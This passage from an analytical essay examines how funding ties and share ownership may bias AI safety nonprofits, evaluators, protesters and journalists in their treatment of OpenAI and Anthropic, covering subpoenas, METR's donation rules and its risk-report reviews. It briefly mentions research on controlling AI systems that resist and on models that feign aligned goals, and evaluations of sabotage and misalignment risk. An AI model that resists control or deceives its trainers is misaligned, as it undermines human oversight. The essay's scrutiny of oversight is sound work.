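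Taylor has responded to worries about the foundation's independence by saying that its tie to the company is deliberate. He argued that the more the company succeeds, the more money the foundation can give away. He also says the structure keeps the company's mission at the centre of its decisions. In an August 2026 recruitment notice, the OpenAI Foundation described itself as a separate corporation that "operates independently" for its charitable purpose. The foundation and the company are legally separate, but they share nine directors, which makes the claim of independence hard to accept. Taylor explains why the foundation could benefit from the company's commercial success, but not what it would do if that success conflicted with safety.

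Critics point out that Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls a large company but has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. OpenAI could copy that arrangement without giving up nonprofit control. An advisory commission that OpenAI set up in 2025 also urged it to separate its charitable mission more clearly from its commercial needs. The commission's advice was not binding, and the commission has since disbanded.

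Eyes on OpenAI wants the foundation to sell some of its shares and invest elsewhere, so that it would lose less if AI valuations collapsed. Selling would also reduce the conflict of interest. The foundation could probably sell a large part of its stake and still control the company, because its power to appoint the board comes from special rights.

### Why control changes the incentive

The nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's former shares owns less than 1% of Anthropic. If it wanted Anthropic to slow down, it could only try persuasion or pay other people to apply pressure. But the OpenAI Foundation could halt a release or replace the company's directors. If it thought OpenAI was reckless, it would have little reason to fund a protest outside the company's offices, even if the foundation's directors didn't care about the share price. The absence of such grants is therefore weaker evidence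 of bias than it would be for a minority shareholder.

The foundation also has more to lose. In the earlier illustration, a campaign added one percentage point to the chance of a pause that would halve a lab's value. For a $167 billion stake, the expected loss is:

$167 billion × 0.01 × 0.5 = $835 million

That is most of what the foundation approved in grants over eight months. Good Ventures had billions of dollars in other assets before its founders gave away their Anthropic shares, whereas the OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. If the foundation's own board ordered a pause, that would hurt the share price too. The endowment therefore gives the foundation a reason not to order one, as well as a reason not to fund campaigners, so its conduct toward the company is a better test of its motives than its grants. If the safety committee held back a profitable model against Altman's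 wishes, that would be strong evidence that the stake does not determine what the foundation does.

The power may be weaker in practice than on paper, as Altman's quick return after his 2023 dismissal suggests. One commenter on Christiano's statement also noted that much of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, before there is any release to halt. A board that expected management to resist it might want strong outside watchdogs, because public pressure could help it enforce an unpopular decision. So even a foundation with formal control could have good reason to fund some of OpenAI's critics.

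The foundation has an even better reason to fund campaigns for rules that bind every lab. It can't order Anthropic or Google to slow down, and its directors may fear that OpenAI would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level requires domestic and international coordination. If the other directors agree, paying for a campaign for industry-wide limits would achieve something that their control of OpenAI cannot. If the foundation refused to support any such campaign, its power over OpenAI would be a less convincing explanation, and its $167 billion stake would be a more plausible one.

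## Who paid for lawsuits, watchdogs and protests against OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation has an obvious reason not to pay for attacks on OpenAI, but an investor in Anthropic might profit from them. If donors who hold Anthropic shares give according to their financial interests, they would likely fund campaigns against OpenAI but not against Anthropic.

Seven actions from 2024 to 2026 allow a rough test of whether donors' stakes soften campaigns against the labs. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI who started a competing AI company in 2023, sued to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, filed an amicus brief in the case, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to it. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, and the Tech Oversight Project published a 50-page report called the OpenAI Files. The coalition Eyes on OpenAI campaigned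 over the company's charitable assets. The other three actions were against Anthropic, all in autumn 2026.

| Action | Target | Demand or complaint | Outcome | Known funders | Funders' stakes in labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's lawsuit | OpenAI | Stop the restructuring; pay damages | Judge refused to block it in March 2025; trial opened in April 2026 | Musk | Owns a competitor |
| Encode's court brief | OpenAI | Stop the restructuring | Same refusal; OpenAI subpoenaed Encode | SFF; others unknown | SFF's main donor, Tallinn, invested in Anthropic |
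| OpenAI Files | OpenAI | Be open about the restructuring | Restructuring went ahead; OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project | Unknown | Unknown |
| Eyes on OpenAI | OpenAI | Put the charitable assets under independent control | Two states approved the restructuring with conditions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nathan Calvin's criticism | Anthropic | Its draft federal bill would override state AI laws | Amodei admitted some mistakes | Encode's funders, if Calvin still worked there | As for Encode |
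| Listing-day protest | Anthropic | Ban recursive self-improvement | About four arrests; no ban | Unknown | Unknown |
| Elliot Callender's hunger strike | Anthropic | Stop developing AI and lobby for a treaty | Reached its tenth day on 2 December 2026 | None known | None known |

Musk comes closest to the predicted behaviour, because he owned part of one lab and sued another. But he runs a direct competitor and says OpenAI broke its promises to him, so his lawsuit is weak evidence about philanthropists who own a small part of Anthropic. Tallinn is the only such philanthropist with a known link, through Encode, to any of the seven actions.

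### Encode's work against both companies

SFF recommended grants for Encode in 2024 and 2025, the second about ten times as large as the first. Some of Tallinn's money therefore probably supported a group that filed a court brief against OpenAI, although SFF's recommenders make most of the funding decisions and the grants may not have paid for the brief.

SFF's support for MIRI, which opposes Anthropic's work as well as OpenAI's, grew even faster than its support for Encode, so the increase for Encode need not have been a reward for attacking OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic.

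Until 2026, Encode's public record fitted the prediction fairly well. It opposed OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic supported the law. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI wrote to the governor's office asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Encode thought this could exempt OpenAI from key parts of the law. OpenAI denied opposing the law and said it had only commented on how to fit it together with other standards.

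In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who had been Encode's general counsel in 2025, published nine criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Among other things, Calvin objected to $500 billion in deals for computing power and to a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin thought it would make blocking a dangerous model extremely hard for the federal government.

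In a long reply, Dario Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended the changes to the scaling policy and listed safety measures that had cost the company money. He also thought something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism nearly every day.

If Calvin was still working for Encode, this is a counterexample to the prediction, because a group that received money from an Anthropic investor attacked Anthropic over a federal law that could be worth a great deal to the company if it replaced stricter state laws. But publishing a list of criticisms is cheaper and less hostile than joining a lawsuit, and Calvin did not ask a court to stop Anthropic from doing anything. The episode shows that Tallinn's money did not keep Encode from criticizing Anthropic, but not that he or any other shareholder would pay for a legal campaign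 against the company.

### OpenAI's demand for lists of donors

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Encode received one too. That month, a process server went to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. By October, at least seven nonprofits had reported subpoenas (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

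OpenAI sent the subpoenas in its defence against Musk, but it asked about much more than Musk. Mowshowitz reproduces the nine requests to Encode in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI asked for documents identifying every person or organisation that had ever given Encode money, with the amount and date of each gift. Other requests covered any donations from Musk, and contact with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit. OpenAI also wanted everything Encode had on SB 53, a law that was not at issue in the case. The Midas Project had to answer a similar demand about its funding and another for its documents on OpenAI's governance.

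Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a routine part of litigation. He found it suspicious that a safety group that had not fully disclosed its funding would side with Musk, and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

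This was a reasonable question, because a judge or journalist reading a brief against OpenAI might well want to know that an Anthropic shareholder had helped pay its author. Encode had also chosen to enter a live court case, so it could expect some questions. There was less reason to question the Midas Project, which had not joined the lawsuit. Kwon explained the questioning by saying that the group had campaigned for the same result as Musk.

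The breadth of the requests is harder to defend. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was hard to see how Musk's possible funding of the nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit at all. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and full compliance would have given the company records of them. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

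### What the groups answered and what the court decided

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. Encode sent a formal objection and refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Johnston's answer about money from Musk was "man I wish". The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, a figure available in its public tax filing. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

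OpenAI offered poor evidence of a connection to Musk. For example, it cited the fact that the chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The company's owners, an elderly couple, explained that they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

A magistrate judge also blocked OpenAI from making further requests for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it, after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling was a rebuke to OpenAI, but it did not settle whether the company was entitled to see a nonprofit's list of donors. Kwon later said that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

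The groups therefore denied taking Musk's money without giving OpenAI a full list of their donors. Nothing that became public supported OpenAI's suspicion about Musk. But even without a subpoena, OpenAI could have found at least one awkward answer to O'Leary's question about shares in competitors. Encode, one of OpenAI's opponents in court, received money from an SFF programme that Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder, pays for. SFF had published its 2024 recommendation for Encode, and Anthropic had named Tallinn as its lead investor in 2021.

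That would have been an effective line of attack, even though it doesn't show that Encode worked with Anthropic or that Encode's legal argument was wrong. In April 2025, the forum commenter Jason predicted that companies such as OpenAI would use donors' Anthropic shares in this way. About five months later, the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, published O'Leary's remarks.

The risk of such attacks gives donors with Anthropic shares a reason not to fund campaigns against OpenAI, because their money could make a good argument easier to dismiss. The prediction relies on the opposite incentive. A donor who wanted to weaken OpenAI might achieve more by letting someone without shares pay. Campaigns against both companies could end up short of money, because these donors may avoid funding campaigns against Anthropic to protect their shares and campaigns against OpenAI for fear of discrediting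 them.

The subpoenas also made it more expensive to criticise OpenAI. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A group with one employee needs a donor willing to cover such costs, and a donor who values privacy may hesitate if a lab's lawyers are asking for names. But the subpoenas also brought Encode and the Midas Project much sympathetic attention, and both refused to stop criticising the company.

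### The protest at Anthropic on its listing day

The protest of 19 November 2026 is the clearest case of people in AI safety choosing to target Anthropic rather than OpenAI. The speakers included David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). That afternoon, police arrested at least four people for blocking the front doors of Anthropic's headquarters. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that one was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI.

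On their website, Ban RSI, the organisers call for a ban, preferably under an international treaty, on large AI companies using any AI more powerful than today's models to help with AI research. Companies could still use current models for research, so progress would continue at its present speed but not accelerate. Stronger models would need safeguards against being used for AI research, like those that already stop people from using models for hacking. Safety research that clearly doesn't make AI more powerful would be exempt.

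This is a smaller demand than a pause, and the organisers call it a bare minimum. They also address it to OpenAI and the other major labs, and don't ask Anthropic to stop alone. They chose Anthropic for the first rally because they thought it had invested the most in recursive self-improvement and had pushed other companies in the same direction. They also didn't want news about the listing to cover only profits.

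One participant gave a similar reason in Raemon (2026), *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*. They suspected that OpenAI would be less committed to recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less committed to it, and thought that Anthropic was steering politicians towards weak rules. Both explanations are about Anthropic's conduct, and neither depends on a donor having an interest in the result.

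The organisers do not name a funder on the website. They may have needed little funding, since they planned the protest only a couple of days ahead, according to *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026), and a few volunteers could have paid for the signs. Large donors may therefore have neither supported the protest nor refused to, in which case it doesn't show what they will fund. A permanent campaign with salaries and lawyers would be a better test. The organisers had a second rally planned for 7 December at the state capitol in Sacramento.

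Tadepalli was glad the protest happened but thought it was far too friendly to Anthropic. Some signs were inside jokes for people in AI safety, and one reminded the company of a promise not to push the frontier. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. A protester named Hu had told another writer that it was hard to oppose Anthropic's staff because "we actually like these people".

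If Tadepalli is right, friendship softened a campaign that had no known donor to please. This supports the view that access and personal ties matter more than shares, at least for protesters. But the organisers may have had a tactical reason for their tone, since sympathetic employees could put pressure on Anthropic from inside. Tadepalli considered this and was not convinced, having helped organise a strike of University of California graduate students in 2022. Most of the students liked their professors, but the strike's organisers did not soften their message, and the professors understood that the strike wasn't personal.

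Four days after the protest, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. Callender wanted Anthropic to stop training and developing AI, and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). This demand was much more hostile than the rally's, and making it cost almost nothing. Donors can decide how large the opposition to a lab becomes and how long it lasts, but a determined person can start without them.

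Few people in AI safety take drastic measures, whoever funds them. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent the movement considers the danger and how open it is to such measures. Grants for them might therefore be scarce because few people want to carry them out.

### Why OpenAI was the easier target

All four actions against OpenAI concerned its restructuring, and critics of Anthropic had nothing similar to challenge. OpenAI began as a charity that took donations. Musk argued that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring before a trial because it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported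 that she offered to hold the trial sooner.

In January 2026 the judge refused to throw out the claim (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*), and opening statements to a jury were due on 28 April (Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026)). State attorneys general could also intervene, because they protect charitable assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring in October 2025 but attached conditions on oversight.

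Anthropic started as a company and raised its money from investors, so it had no charitable donors who could accuse it of breaking a promise and no charitable assets for a coalition like Eyes on OpenAI to defend. Even a donor with no shares in either company would therefore have found more legal work to support against OpenAI. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a secret funder isn't needed to explain Encode's brief in support of Musk's case, since safety groups had an obvious reason to support it: they thought the restructuring would weaken the nonprofit's control over a dangerous technology.

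OpenAI was also the larger company for most of the period. In autumn 2025 it was worth about half a trillion dollars, more than twice as much as Anthropic. Anthropic's valuation then grew about fivefold by June 2026, and the three actions against it in the table came in the following months. Campaigners seem to have turned to Anthropic as it became more important, though PauseAI US had already advertised a protest there in November 2024.

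The two companies also treated their critics differently, which affected what people wrote about them. OpenAI had demanded private documents from its critics, while Anthropic's chief executive had answered a critic in public. Mowshowitz, who had received a gift from Tallinn, described OpenAI's subpoenas as "paranoid lawfare" but called Anthropic "a frustrating company". This difference in tone is consistent with favouring Anthropic because Tallinn had invested in it, but a writer with no connection to Tallinn could have judged OpenAI more harshly solely because of how it treated its critics.

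### How much seven cases can show

The seven actions neither confirm nor refute the prediction. For most of them the important funders are unknown, and the one donor with a known Anthropic investment has a possible link to an action on each side. The seven are also prominent cases rather than a random sample, so they leave out quiet campaigns and proposals that never got funding.

Even if every action funded by donors with Anthropic shares had targeted OpenAI, this would have been weak evidence of bias. Suppose these donors had funded three actions. If half of the campaigns seeking money were against each company, unbiased donors would have funded three against OpenAI about 13% of the time (0.5³), which might arouse suspicion. But if 80% of the campaigns were against OpenAI, because of its size and the charity-law claim, the figure would be about 51% (0.8³). These percentages are only illustrative,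 since nobody has counted the campaigns that sought money.

The most useful missing evidence is about expensive campaigns. The actions against Anthropic included no lawsuit or long investigation, and if shareholders had declined to pay for one, that would fit the prediction. But the Midas Project co-published a 50-page report on OpenAI and gathered more than 10,000 signatures for an open letter with very little money, so an equally determined critic of Anthropic could probably have done the same without a rich donor. A proposal for a well-planned lawsuit against Anthropic, with a strong legal claim and a request for a few million dollars, would test its shareholders much better than any of these seven cases.

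## METR and other nonprofits that limit money from labs

Nonprofit evaluators and journalists can damage a lab without campaigning against it, by publishing a bad test result or reporting something the company wants kept quiet. They can also soften such work unasked because they fear losing a grant. Several such nonprofits therefore restrict whose money they take.

### METR's donation rules

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests what frontier models can do on their own and reviews labs' arguments that their models are safe. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it was generally much stricter than this in practice, and that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality. It did not name the donors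 it turned down or give the amounts.

METR's published rule is now stricter too. Its donation page, *Why donate?*, bars all gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The page describes a risk assessment that METR carried out in February and March 2026, so this version was written after that. An undated and probably older forum post by METR's founder, Beth Barnes (posting as elizabethbarnes), set a much looser limit. METR was then open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

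The words "at the direction of" matter because many Anthropic employees will give through donor-advised funds, where the fund's sponsor is legally the donor. Without those words, an employee could recommend a grant to METR from such a fund. The ban doesn't obviously cover people who have left a lab and kept their shares.

Pooled funds are another gap in METR's limits on lab money. METR accepts money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Transformer expected Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gives to one of these funds and the fund's staff choose METR, METR receives money that came from Anthropic shares, even though the employee didn't direct the gift.

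The ban is likely to be expensive, because METR is now refusing gifts from lab employees who have pledged billions of dollars to charity. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with labs for researchers, that the labs' pay was rising very fast, and that fundraising limited how many people METR could hire. The ban is a sign that METR takes the problem seriously, since it could have kept the looser rule if it only wanted to look independent.

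### Who pays for METR

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models and large amounts of free use, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives. A lab that disliked a report could withdraw the access, though doing so would make the lab look bad.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and Dylan Field, co-founder of the design software company Figma. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

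METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its funders, which counts against Bass's claim that METR depends on Good Ventures. But the list is incomplete, and METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which had received money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

Some of the named funders have links to Anthropic shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to METR, and the fund's main donor, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, which bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares. METR lists the names without giving amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would lose if these donors withdrew. But it has many other donors, and any single donor would find it hard to dictate what it publishes.

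### Other groups' rules

The Tarbell Center, which places journalists in newsrooms and pays for reporting on AI, has rules much like METR's. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, does paid work for labs. The table compares their rules with those of three safety groups that Transformer checked in March 2026.

| Group | Money from labs | Gifts from lab employees | Named funders with links to Anthropic shares |
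|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free model use | Banned | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences |
| Tarbell Center | None from frontier developers | Not currently accepted | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Epoch AI | Accepted | No rule stated | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No rule stated | No published rule in March 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (MIRI) |

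None of the last three groups appears to have published a rule on employees' gifts since March. They may still turn some gifts down, as METR did before it adopted its ban. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has a broader rule on company money than METR does. It takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology industry, according to a 2022 statement quoted in the Longterm Wiki.

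Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, Epoch developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and audited the data in 2026. Its only listed project with Anthropic was a small pilot in 2024. Epoch promises to disclose industry sponsorship, and before agreeing to a partnership it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

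Epoch probably depends far more on Coefficient Giving than on its contracts with labs. It lists about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total is roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. This share leaves out small gifts and contract income, whose size Epoch does not publish.

Epoch also invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Like Tallinn, it reasons that the investments will pay off in the situations where its work matters most. Epoch, which tells the public how fast AI is advancing, therefore gains a little when investors become more optimistic about AI.

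### Living on a shareholder's grants

A nonprofit can refuse all money from a lab and still depend on grants from a foundation that owns the lab's shares. Redwood Research is an example. According to TNW, Coefficient awarded it $36,566,000 in November 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under control even if they resist, and on models that pretend to share their trainers' goals. Coefficient's main funder, Good Ventures, may hold nearly half its assets in Anthropic shares.

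This could influence Redwood in two ways, and their likely sizes are very different. Suppose that Good Ventures does hold 46% of its assets in Anthropic, and that a damaging report by Redwood knocks 10% off Anthropic's share price. The foundation's assets would fall by 4.6%. If Coefficient then cut every grant by the same proportion, a repeat of Redwood's grant would shrink by about $1.7 million:

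$36.6 million × 0.46 × 0.10 ≈ $1.7 million

Few nonprofit reports could move the share price of a trillion-dollar company by that much, and a group that wrote one would become famous. So the effect on the foundation's portfolio gives Redwood little reason to hold back. But if Redwood thought the report would annoy Coefficient or its donors, it might fear losing the whole grant, even if the funder owned no shares. A five-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing the grant would cost Redwood more, on average, than the fall in the share price.

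Redwood's best-known investigation concerned OpenAI, not Anthropic. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. If Anthropic shares influenced that work at all, they would have given the investigators a reason to be harsh. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended using charitable money for such work, arguing that government moves more slowly and labs shouldn't regulate themselves. That is a strong reason to pay for outside scrutiny, but it doesn't explain why one foundation should pay for so much of it.

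Spreading the funding among many donors would reduce the danger, though not if they all made their money from the same company. If ten Anthropic employees each gave a tenth of a group's budget, the group would be less vulnerable to one donor's displeasure but would still have very little protection against a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares.

### Anthropic's requirement for its own reviewers

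Anthropic also wrote, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This goes further than the rule against financial interests in its February scaling policy. Anthropic also announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six evaluators moved in, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

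METR satisfies the rule about money better than the rule about operations. Its evaluators need access to Anthropic's documents, staff and models, which the company can withdraw. This dependence is hard to avoid without a law that gives evaluators a right of access.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that a former Anthropic employee had also recently joined METR. Former employees often keep shares in a company, so a strict reading of Anthropic's rule would keep such a person off its reviews until they no longer held any.

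The rule fits awkwardly with Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, the consulting firm. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. It expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and expected Accenture to do the same.

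Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's billion went to the firm, it would make up only about 0.3% of revenue. But Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the evaluations, could come to depend on Anthropic much more. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a reason to want customers to think AI is safe. METR has neither incentive.

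### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety reports several times. Its sharpest criticism came in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued in that section that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

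Much of the dispute was about a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey was little help in judging the risk because it had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the research itself.

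METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. When Anthropic planned corrections, METR published an updated review but advised readers to use the original, so the corrections didn't obscure the criticism. METR had also published two versions of its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between them.

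Five months after the May review, Anthropic gave METR much more access. METR could not have known this would happen, but it suggests that a group can criticise Anthropic's evidence quite severely and keep its cooperation. It doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

METR reached a conclusion less favorable to Anthropic in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. If so, Anthropic had missed a warning it was supposed to notice. METR published this embarrassing finding two weeks before the company's shares were listed for sale to the public.

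These reviews count against the idea that METR's funding or access keeps it quiet. They are weaker evidence that the funding and access have no effect at all, because METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk was low. A reviewer who wanted to seem tough without seriously harming Anthropic might criticise the reasoning and accept the result, but an honest reviewer who believed the risk was low would have done the same. To tell which explanation is right, someone with no ties to Anthropic would have to review the same evidence.

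Outsiders can't do that, because much of the evidence is secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement about the redacted evidence.

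Anthropic had even more control under earlier terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. An unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious, so Anthropic improved the terms when it dropped the veto for the six embedded evaluators.

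METR's main conflict of interest may be social rather than financial. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works in a building that hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

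METR's ties extend to OpenAI. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from labs are well suited to judging what models can do. That is true, but banning gifts from lab employees doesn't prevent a conflict of interest when a reviewer is an employee's spouse or former housemate.

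### The charge that Anthropic's money pays for alarm

Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint. In the September 2026 post that called for a congressional investigation, Bass argued that Anthropic-linked money pays journalists to frighten people about AI and then pays METR to supply the remedy. According to Bass, Anthropic's allies can spend more on spreading alarm as its shares rise. The alarm then advertises the power of Anthropic's models and increases the chance of the regulation that Bass thinks the company wants.

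Other critics have made narrower claims about the press. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that Tarbell's fellowship grew from seven journalists in 2024 to 16 in 2025, while newsrooms were cutting staff. NBC News took on a fellow whose salary came from an outside party, a month before it announced major layoffs. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that Time, Bloomberg and The Verge have also had Tarbell fellows. A newsroom that can't afford its own AI reporter has a reason to accept one whose salary someone else pays, and the funder can at least influence which subjects get covered.

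The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Tarbell's funders, but that doesn't mean the money serves Anthropic. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, reported that Tarbell offered grants of up to $20,000 in June 2026, and that the first subject it listed was "accountability reporting on frontier AI companies".

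The Washington Examiner's example from another outlet also fits the theory poorly. Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left publication, which later ran an article arguing that people need to be able to sue AI companies. Such lawsuits could cost Anthropic a lot. The grant was for journalism on economic growth and related policies, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy meant to fund that article, but it didn't stop The Argument from publishing it.

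The dates also weaken Bass's argument. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work in 2017, four years before Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares, so the concern about AI can't have begun as a way to promote the company. The shares could have increased the spending later. Epoch's grants from Coefficient, for example, grew from about $2 million in June 2022 to $22.7 million in October 2026, while Anthropic's valuation rose sharply. But most of Coefficient's past giving came from Facebook wealth. Epoch is also a poor example of an alarmist group, since it does no lobbying and takes no position on whether AI progress is good.

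Bass's argument is also hard to test, because almost any behaviour fits it. Bass could read a nonprofit's praise of Anthropic as help for its patron, and its warnings that Anthropic's models are dangerous as advertising for them. Bass even treats Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over safety, as a product of the network, although the ban Coxon later spoke in favour of would restrict Anthropic's own research.

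Still, the two charges could be compatible, because an Anthropic shareholder could benefit if nonprofits made people afraid of AI in general and then certified Anthropic as the careful company. METR's November finding about the missed warning doesn't fit that plan. Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First Action are closer to what Bass describes, because the company chose the recipient and supports the rules the group promotes. But that money went directly from a lab to an advocacy group and didn't involve METR, Tarbell or Good Ventures.

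### Measured effects of corporate gifts

Economists have found that nonprofits tend to speak up for companies that give them money. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2025) studied public comments on proposed US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. They used tax forms from large companies' charitable arms to see which nonprofits had received grants, then checked whether those nonprofits commented on the same rules as the companies, and what the nonprofits wrote.

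According to the 2018 working paper, a nonprofit that had recently received a grant from a company was more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. Its comments were closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were, and this was not because it used the same words to argue the opposite side. Regulators' discussion of the final rule was also closer to a company's comments when the company's recent grantees had commented. The researchers concluded that companies use grants strategically to obtain favourable comments.

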